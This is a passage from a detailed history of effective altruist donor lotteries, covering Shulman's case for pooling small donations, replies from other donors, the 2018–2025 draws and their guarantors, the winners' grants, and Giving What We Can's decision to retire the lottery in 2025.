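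Open Philanthropy spreads its money across views like these. A donor who gives more weight to animals or future generations can therefore do better by her own standards by funding things it passes over. This advantage comes from her different values rather than greater efficiency, so someone with Open Philanthropy's values would not see it as an advantage.

### Climbing in stages

Shulman concluded that the best size for a donor was somewhere between $100,000 and $100 million. His lottery announcement had recommended a narrower range of $50,000 to $500,000, but only as a first target for small donors.

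As with the second bet open to Christiano's winner, climbing in stages at fair odds doesn't lower a donor's overall chance. It also lets her do some research after the first win and then decide whether to continue. Suppose she pays $1,000 for a 1% chance of directing $100,000, which she could then exchange for a 10% chance of $1 million. If V(x) is the good she can do with x dollars, her expected good is

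1/100 × the larger of V($100,000) and V($1 million)/10,

and she makes the comparison when she knows more about both. The price is that she needs to do this research one time in 100, where a single bet on $1 million would call for it one time in 1,000.

She will often want to stop at $100,000. Suppose her best opportunity can use only $300,000 and the next best does half as much good per dollar. Giving $1 million would then do as much good as giving $650,000 if the best opportunity could use it all, so a 10% chance of winning $1 million is worth $65,000. She would do better to give the $100,000 directly. A charity that was counting on her money would also have trouble planning around her second bet.

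Shulman suggested that someone who reaches $1 million or $10 million build a team or join other middle-sized donors. He preferred several such groups to one because they would bring in more points of view and avoid some of the problems of a single large funder.

### The evidence from early grants

Shulman's main example was the EA Giving Group. Nick Beckstead had helped run it since 2012 with an anonymous partner who supplied most of the money. By 2016, Beckstead was also recommending grants for Open Philanthropy. The two met every three weeks and mostly funded young organisations working on effective altruism or global catastrophic risks, especially those from advanced AI. The largest recipients included the Future of Life Institute, which works on such risks, and Founders Pledge, which asks entrepreneurs to promise part of their proceeds to charity.

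Open Philanthropy entered both areas later. In 2015, Karnofsky had explained that it wasn't yet funding effective altruist organisations because the grants would take a lot of staff time, complicate the organisations' independence and make it harder to explain where Open Philanthropy disagreed with the movement. Other donors already knew the organisations well and could give more easily. He also didn't think the opportunities were outstanding enough to outweigh these problems. The other reasons fit Shulman's theory well, but this last one suggests that Open Philanthropy may have thought less of the grants than Shulman did.

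Small and middle-sized donors were also the first to fund animal welfare. Shulman's weakest example was Thomas Mather, who contributed to work on using gene drives against the parasitic disease schistosomiasis and commissioned a report on it. Open Philanthropy began funding gene drives soon afterwards, and Shulman acknowledged that Mather's effort was much less independent than the others.

He conceded that Open Philanthropy's later arrival does not prove that the early donors beat its last dollar, since that dollar will be spent with much more information. He thought it plausible that arriving early is worthwhile across a portfolio of such cases. But he picked the cases from fields that Open Philanthropy went on to fund, and without a list of early bets that nobody followed, readers can't tell how the whole portfolio did. Beckstead's view that the grants had "gone well overall" was also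 a judgment of his own work. One private individual supplied most of the EA Giving Group's money, so its record is better evidence for middle-sized donors than for small ones, who would need a lottery to reach that size.

Beckstead did report that promising and neglected opportunities had become harder to find since Open Philanthropy arrived. This is what diminishing returns would predict.

### Replies from other donors

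Owen Cotton-Barratt had thought there was little to gain or lose from a lottery, but wrote that Shulman had persuaded him it was probably a good idea for many small donors. One of his remaining reasons to hold back was that a donor can help a young charity grow faster by promising it money for future years. A lottery entrant can't easily do this because she doesn't know whether she will have any money to direct. The entrants could all commit their future donations to a draw held today, but they would have to trust one another far more than Christiano's entrants did. Shulman agreed that this mattered for charities with few possible donors, but he thought such charities were a limited part of the field and that better-informed donors could give them multi-year grants.

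Cotton-Barratt also thought that people who work in an important field might keep some money for small funding gaps they are well placed to notice, so that they don't have to take up a larger funder's time. Shulman replied that this works if the gaps are smaller than the donor's savings, but that if they are often bigger, she should pool her money with others.

Large funders do seem to leave small funding gaps. *A qualitative case for LTFF*, which argues for supporting the Long-Term Future Fund, reports that Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants tended to be in the high hundreds of thousands of dollars or the low millions. People who needed less had to look elsewhere, and sometimes the fund was the only place they could apply. The fund has an interest in pointing this out, but large funders have a clear reason to leave such gaps, since a small grant can take nearly as long to assess as a large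 one.

Another commenter thought Shulman had chosen the wrong comparison, because even if a small donor could match Open Philanthropy, both might do less good per dollar than a small donor could have done a few years earlier. This would give someone who weighs charity against other uses of her money a reason to give less, though it wouldn't matter to someone who gives a fixed sum every year. Shulman thought the question deserved a separate post. He added that donors who look for neglected opportunities had lost some but not all of their advantage, and that Open Philanthropy was also finding areas that might be better than GiveWell's top charities. His reply doesn't refute the commenter, because funging guarantees a small donor only the value of the large donor's last dollar, which falls as large donors run out of good opportunities.

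### Small donors and much larger funders (2021 to 2026)

By 2021, large donors had committed roughly $46 billion to effective altruist causes and were giving away about 1% of it a year. A critic on the Forum wrote a "red team" of small donations, looking for weak points in the case for them. The critic asked why a small donor should think something is good if Open Philanthropy has not funded it, and why she should add more if it has. Funging doesn't help if the foundation is short of staff and ideas rather than money, because the dollar the small donor frees stays in its account.

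The writer being criticized replied that more money lowers the standard that grants must meet, so more of them are funded. In his example, the first $1 billion spent on a problem does 1,000 units of good per dollar, the next $10 billion does 100 and the next $100 billion does 10. If large donors already have $10 billion, small donors who add $1 million do 100 units of good per dollar. That is less than the average of 190 for the existing money, but far from zero. Someone else in the discussion doubted that the foundation should hold money back for AI risk, where the time left to act may be short. This is a serious problem for funging, because the foundation could save a dollar until after the years when it would have been most useful.

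Since then, the foundation has begun to spend faster. Berger (2026) reported in *2025 Letter from the CEO* that it had directed over $1 billion in 2025. On 18 November 2025, Open Philanthropy announced that it had changed its name to Coefficient Giving and that Tuna and Moskovitz intend to give away the vast majority of their wealth within their lifetimes (Coefficient Giving, 2025). It also opened its funds to other donors and invited people who want to give more than $250,000 a year to get in touch, so a large lottery winner might now be able to add to its grants directly.

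Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) estimates roughly what the last dollar spent on global health achieves. A health grant must now save a year of healthy life for every $100, compared with about $50 before. Coefficient Giving halved its standard mainly because it expects much more money later from Good Ventures and others, although it warns that this depends on some very volatile assets. It aims to make its marginal global health grants about as good as GiveWell's. A small donor who gives to GiveWell's recommendations should therefore achieve roughly as much as she would by funging, without having to send the email.

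Expecting a lot of new money also strengthens the case for giving early. *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (Kaufman 2025) considers what would happen if employees of the AI company Anthropic became rich and gave heavily to causes Kaufman supports. Suppose others will give a charity $1 million this year and $10 million next year, and he has $200,000 to give. If he gives it all now instead of half each year, the second $100,000 raises this year's funding by 9%, whereas it would have raised next year's by only 1%. Under Shulman's logarithmic returns, that $100,000 does about nine times as much good this year as it would next year. Kaufman wishes he had given more to 80,000 Hours before Open Philanthropy began funding it, though he notes that Anthropic could fail or its employees could prefer other causes.

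Coefficient Giving thinks there is room for other donors. In December 2025, Coefficient Giving (2025) published its staff's suggestions for individual donors and noted that many were particularly good fits for individuals, though not necessarily its strongest grantees. It welcomes independent advisers in AI safety, and estimates that philanthropists spend about 20 times as much on climate change as on AI safety. Coefficient Giving has an interest in giving this advice because it has been trying to recruit other donors, but few people know more than its staff about which grants it has turned down.

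*We need unhobbled donors*, a 2026 essay by someone who works on AI safety policy and communications, lists gaps that closely match Shulman's reasons. Projects often wait three to six months for a decision, large funders avoid risks to their reputation, and watchdogs need money from people without ties to the companies they watch. The essay recommends that individuals start new projects that large funders can expand later. A lottery could help, since one winner can back an unusual project that a committee would reject.

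But a lottery is a poor way to fill some of the other gaps on the list. The essay recommends gifts to groups that can lobby without limit. These gifts are not tax-deductible, and a lottery run through a charitable fund generally can't make them. The essay also recommends giving directly to political candidates, where the law caps each donor at $7,000. Ten people with $7,000 each can give a candidate $70,000, but if one of them wins all the money in a lottery, the winner can give only $7,000 of it.

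## The later lotteries, what the winners did, and why the series stopped (2017 to 2026)

The Centre for Effective Altruism ran the second lottery in the winter of 2017 to 2018, and Christiano again guaranteed the pot. According to Deere, entrants paid through the Centre's website, so they no longer had to send money to an individual they didn't know. The lottery then moved to EA Funds, a service that lets donors give to funds run by experienced managers. Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge part of their income to charity, took over for the round that opened in late 2022. The draw dates and pots below come from its *Donor Lottery* page.

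| Draw | Run by | Pots | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2018 | Centre for Effective Altruism | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| January 2019 | EA Funds | $100,000 and $500,000 | $600,000 |
| January 2020 | EA Funds | $100,000 and $500,000 | $600,000 |
| January 2021 | EA Funds | $20,000, $100,000 and $500,000 | $620,000 |
| January 2022 | EA Funds | $100,000, $500,000 and $2 million | $2.6 million |
| January 2023 | Giving What We Can | $100,000, $500,000 and $2 million | $2.6 million |
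| January 2024 | Giving What We Can | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| January 2025 | Giving What We Can | $200,000 | $200,000 |

### Block sizes and rounds without a winner

The later lotteries returned to Christiano's original plan of a pot with a fixed size, now called the block size. According to Giving What We Can's *Donor Lottery* rules, if entries exceeded the block, the organisers opened another block of the same size. If entries fell short, the unsold numbers went to a guarantor, whose money is called the backstop. Shulman was the guarantor for the 2019-20 lottery, using discretionary funds he held at the Centre for Effective Altruism, according to the Centre's *Announcing the 2019-20 Donor Lottery*.

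A round could therefore end with no entrant winning. Giving What We Can lists 19 entries in the smaller draw of January 2019, ranging from $10 to about $9,400 and totaling $33,880. The guarantor held the other 66.1% of the numbers and won. In the $500,000 draw five minutes later, the guarantor held 66.2% of the block, but Giving What We Can records that the winner was an anonymous entrant with $31,955 and a 6.4% chance. In January 2022, nobody won the $100,000 block, while entrants won the other two, according to *The 2021 EA Funds Donor Lottery is now open* (2021).

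In the January 2025 draw, 21 donors gave $108,577.65 towards a $200,000 block, an average of about $5,170 each. There was a 54.3% chance that one of them would win. The guarantor would add $91,422.35 if one did, and would direct the donors' $108,577.65 if none did. Multiplying each amount by its probability gives about $49,600 in both cases, so the guarantor could expect to break even, as Christiano would have without his fee. An anonymous donor won and could recommend where the whole $200,000 went.

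A guarantor breaks even on average but still needs a lot of money and a tolerance for large swings. *The 2023 Giving What We Can donor lottery is now open* records that Giving What We Can offered a single block of $100,000 when its guarantor withdrew before the 2023 round. The pots had totaled $2.6 million a year earlier. In the following round, Giving What We Can was still looking for guarantors and expected to open bigger pots if it found enough money. The size of the lottery depended at least as much on one or two wealthy supporters as on demand from small donors.

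That demand doesn't seem to have grown much. The first lottery raised $45,650 from 18 people. The two draws in January 2019 raised about $202,800, and the last lottery raised roughly half that.

### Slow grants from the first winner

Telleen-Lawton, who won the first lottery, made two grants. In 2017 he gave $25,000 to the Czech Association for Effective Altruism, which had been run entirely by volunteers. It was the largest donation the group had received, and it paid for the equivalent of one full-time employee. In his *Donor Lottery Debrief*, he estimated that the group would otherwise have needed at least eight more months to hire someone. He thought the head start had helped it raise money elsewhere and organise several projects, including a summer school on AI. He based the estimate on conversations with Jan Kulveit, who was well informed but not neutral, since he was one of the group's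 leaders.

Telleen-Lawton made the second grant in the spring of 2020, after a friend told him about Epidemic Forecasting. The new project combined epidemic models with the judgments of skilled forecasters to advise governments and others on Covid-19. It was already deciding how many forecasters and engineers to hire, and he feared that larger funders would take too long. He committed the remaining $23,500 and added some of his own money. By August, Vox had cited the project's research, and drug companies looking for help with vaccine trials had shortlisted it.

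Telleen-Lawton says that without the lottery he would have spent a couple of hours choosing among organisations he already knew. With $46,000 to give, he looked for projects where his money would change what was done. He no longer wanted to support well-known groups that large funders already covered, which slowed him down, and he took over three years to give everything away.

The money grew by almost $3,000 in that time. He thought it would have grown by at least $5,000 more in an index fund, and called not using one his clearest mistake. He thought his biggest mistake was probably not telling more people that he was looking for projects, since neither recipient knew about him until he or a friend found them. He credited living in the San Francisco Bay Area with helping him hear about projects early, though both groups he funded were outside it. A commenter in Sweden doubted that living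 there helped, and knew of two projects that needed money.

In Shulman's argument, part of a small donor's advantage comes from giving before a field grows, so a winner who takes three years to decide may lose some of it. In this case, though, waiting allowed the winner to fund a project that didn't exist when he won.

### Gleave's grants and an attempt to measure them

Adam Gleave won $100,000 in January 2018. He funded ALLFED, which studies how to feed people after a global catastrophe; AI Impacts; the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute; and a group that researches the suffering of wild animals. By November he had published a long account of his choices, *2017 donor lottery report* (Gleave, 2018), partly because several of the groups still needed money. He wrote it mainly for other donors.

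Sempere (2021) gave an outside estimate of the results in *Relative Impact of the First 10 EA Forum Prize Winners*. One unit was the value of a particularly valuable research paper, such as *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, and a fairly valuable paper counted as a tenth of a unit. Sempere estimated that Gleave's grants were worth between 0.5 and 4 units, and Gleave's report on them between 0.05 and 0.25.

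The grant estimate mostly comes from an assumption about researchers' output. If a new researcher at such a group costs $20,000 to $40,000 a year, $100,000 pays for 30 to 60 months of work. Sempere assumed each month produces 0.01 to 0.05 units, which gives 0.3 to 3 units, not counting any benefit to the groups' reputations. But when he later worked backwards from the papers and budget of an established AI safety organisation, he got only 0.002 to 0.015 units per month. He suggested ALLFED might really have been about five times as productive while it was starting up. He also warned readers not to take any of the numbers too seriously.

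Sempere separately considered how much better it was that Gleave had won rather than another entrant. His first answer was "not much", since the other entrants he recognised also seemed capable. He became more positive when he learned that Gleave had gone on to help manage the Long-Term Future Fund. His estimate ranged from −0.05 to 0.5 units, so he couldn't rule out that an average entrant would have done slightly better. This estimate is weak evidence of whether the lottery was worthwhile, because any winner would have had the benefits of a larger sum.

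### Rheingans-Yoo and half a million dollars

The anonymous entrant who won $500,000 in January 2019 was Ross Rheingans-Yoo, a trader in Hong Kong. He expected to fund work on the long-term future or on effective altruism itself. But as he explained in *2018-19 Donor Lottery Report, pt. 1* (2020), he found that wealthy donors already knew the main groups working on the long-term future well. He also found it hard to judge effective altruist organisations in London and California from Hong Kong. He considered passing the money to one of the EA Funds, but had much the same difficulty judging their recent grants.

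Rheingans-Yoo decided that a donor of his size should look for one thing that other funders have got wrong. If a charity has ten features that each multiply its effectiveness, other donors might examine five, guess the rest, and fund the charity until its next project looks slightly worse than the alternatives. A donor who discovers that the others underrated the tenth feature can conclude that the next project deserves money without checking the other nine. This takes much less research, but it works only if most money still comes from donors who examine the whole charity. Rheingans-Yoo guessed that up to about 20% of the money could safely come from donors like him.

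He applied this to the Good Food Institute, which promotes alternatives to farmed meat. He thought animal welfare donors overestimated how many people moral arguments would persuade, and so underrated a group that tries to compete on price and taste. Early in 2020 he decided to give $120,000 to its European affiliate and $45,000 to its Asian one.

Then the pandemic began, and he looked for responses that other funders were neglecting. *2018-19 Donor Lottery Report, pt. 2* (2020) describes four more grants:

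- $100,000 to Fast Grants, which answered applications for Covid-19 research within 48 hours.
- $80,000 to COVID-END, which tried to stop policymakers' researchers from duplicating one another's reviews of the evidence.
- $15,000 to the Bottleneck Fund, which made small grants for water and sanitation.
- $6,400 to Ian David Moss, a consultant, to investigate further options.

By December 2020 he had allocated $366,400. He said Moss's extra work had not produced anything he thought worth funding, although he still considered it a good bet, and that he hadn't tried to measure what COVID-END did with the money. He wished he had given Fast Grants everything left over from his other grants, $233,600 instead of $100,000. He also wished he had started sooner and asked publicly for proposals as soon as he won.

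Some of these grants fit the argument for lotteries better than others. The gift to the Bottleneck Fund increased its budget by about 60%, so its size clearly mattered. The $100,000 given to Fast Grants was only about 0.25% of the more than $40 million it had distributed by the end of the year. If that grant did more good than Rheingans-Yoo's usual giving, it was because he chose well, and the larger sum had given him a reason to spend time choosing.

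Patrick Brinich-Langlois won the $500,000 draw of January 2021. Six months later, in *What would you do if you had half a million dollars?* (2021), he listed his options for improving the long-term future and asked readers to fill in a survey about them. Telleen-Lawton and Rheingans-Yoo both wished they had done more to ask publicly for proposals. Some readers thought Brinich-Langlois would probably do best to give the money to professional grantmakers, which raised the question of why he had needed a lottery.

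### Whether winners should explain themselves

In the comments on Deere's 2017 announcement, a potential entrant asked whether winners had to justify their grants, as Telleen-Lawton had. After Gleave's report won a prize and much praise, one reader worried that other winners would feel obliged to copy it. They might then avoid new, small or risky projects, or ones they trusted for reasons they couldn't publish. He guessed such projects could do two to ten times as much good per dollar as the ones institutions already fund.

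Another reader divided grants into those a winner can justify publicly, those she can justify only privately, and those she can't justify at all. Suppose a publicly justifiable grant does 1 unit of good per dollar, a privately justifiable one does b units, and an unjustifiable one does nothing. If reports push everyone towards the first kind, they do harm when more than 1/b of the other grants are privately justifiable. That threshold is a half if b is 2 and a tenth if b is 10.

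But the reader thought that ten was too high for an average winner, and that a conspicuous failure could do net harm by damaging other projects' reputations. He also doubted that the typical entrant had any private information that would help. The first reader replied that an entrant didn't need private information, only people she had good reason to trust. He could name about a dozen such opportunities, and guessed that a typical winner would have one or two. Telleen-Lawton's second grant, which came through a friend, is an example.

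Nobody was required to publish a report, but some donors seem to have stayed out because they thought they would have to. A commenter on Rheingans-Yoo's first report pointed out that a donor who enters and publishes nothing doesn't displace anyone who would have written a report. This is exactly right for a lottery with a fixed block, because the guarantor would otherwise have held her lottery numbers.

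In practice, reports became rare. By early 2025, the most recent one on a winner's grants was still about the 2018-19 lottery.

### What donors lose by not choosing

A lottery saves time because most entrants never do the research. If ten donors like the one in Hoffman's example enter, one person does five hours of research instead of ten people doing fifty hours in total. The other nine don't get the practice, and they have less to contribute when people discuss where to give. Shulman answered this objection in *Donor lotteries*, Cotton-Barratt shared the concern, and it was one reason Kaufman mildly opposed lotteries in 2022.

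How much is lost depends on what entrants would have done otherwise. Telleen-Lawton would have spent about two hours comparing familiar names, and nobody would have learned much from that. His search as a winner led to two unusual grants and a public account of his mistakes. For someone like the blogger who was already investigating Tostan, the loss would be much larger. Entering a lottery also makes it harder to persuade other people to give. A commenter on the 2017 announcement noted that a donor who enters a lottery has a complicated answer when a friend asks where her money goes, and may have to admit that it could go to a cause she thinks is useless.

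### Good for each entrant, but good for giving overall?

In November 2020, EA Forum readers discussed the problem more generally in the comments on *Why you should give to a donor lottery this giving season* (2020). One reader agreed that entering a lottery was good for an individual donor but wasn't sure that encouraging everyone to enter would improve giving overall.

If entrants share the same values and their choices don't affect one another, a lottery is better for the group exactly when it is better for each entrant. For example, if ten entrants contribute equal amounts and each would do more than ten times as much good with ten times the money, the lottery raises the expected good done by each entrant and by the group.

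The disagreement is mostly about how donors' choices affect one another. Another commenter preferred that people with an unusual idea fund it directly, because many small experiments give the movement more varied views than one large decision. Buonanno, the later winner, feared people might take a random winner's opinions too seriously compared with those of a grantmaker selected for skill. But he also remembered reading criticisms of GiveWell while deciding where to give $10,000, and thinking the sum was too small to justify checking them.

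For a donor who already intends to give to a fund, the lottery adds little. One commenter called it "a total waste" to enter, win and then give to the Long-Term Future Fund as planned. The commenter also thought that Telleen-Lawton's grants, made when money was scarcer, might have had ten times the expected value of what would otherwise have happened. So the benefit seems to depend on the winner being open to something the funds won't do.

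AnonymousEAForumAccount (2025) made the broadest criticism in *Donor Lotteries Aren't Worth the Effort*, arguing that EA Funds achieves the same economies of scale in a better way. EA Funds chooses managers for their ability, they gain experience from year to year, and donors find it easier to understand. A lottery trains a new amateur each time, and few winners publish what they learn or become professional grantmakers.

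Neel Nanda replied that the critic had mistaken the main benefit, which for him, as for Hoffman, was saving effort, even if a winner gave to the same places as before. More research would be a bonus, and he could still give to EA Funds if that looked best. A reader called Larks added that extra research improves the winner's grants even if nobody else sees it.

The critic answered that winners may overestimate their own ability, and that even comparing EA Funds with the alternatives takes time. A winner might need a few months, or around 500 hours, to beat a professional manager on a grant of $100,000 to $200,000. If an hour of her time is worth $50 to charity, that costs $25,000, so a $150,000 grant would have to do about 17% more good than EA Funds would to make up for her time. If she spent 40 hours, it would have to do a little over 1% more good. The critic found it implausible that a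 randomly chosen effective altruist could beat a manager in a week. Rheingans-Yoo's method suggests that a winner could if she happens to know one relevant thing that the managers don't. Nobody has compared the winners' grants with those that EA Funds made in the same years.

### Why Giving What We Can stopped

Six weeks after that exchange, on 10 April 2025, Giving What We Can dropped the lottery along with nine other projects. In *GWWC is retiring 10 initiatives* (2025), it explained that it had spread its staff and money across too many projects, and wanted to concentrate on reaching a million pledgers who give $3 billion a year. It didn't think it was the best organisation to run a lottery, but hoped another would run one. It didn't cite weak demand or disappointing grants as reasons.

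Giving What We Can counted 16 lotteries since 2018, with $4.7 million in winnings, including the rounds that earlier hosts ran. It promised to keep helping winners who hadn't yet allocated all their money, and offered its source code and advice to a successor, which would have to set up its own legal and financial arrangements. It was in preliminary talks with EA Funds and the Centre for Effective Altruism, the lottery's two previous hosts.

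Neither appears to have taken it back, and there seems to have been no public donor lottery since the January 2025 draw. When someone asked on the Forum whether there would be one for 2025, another user replied that people could organise it themselves if enough were interested, as they had the first time.
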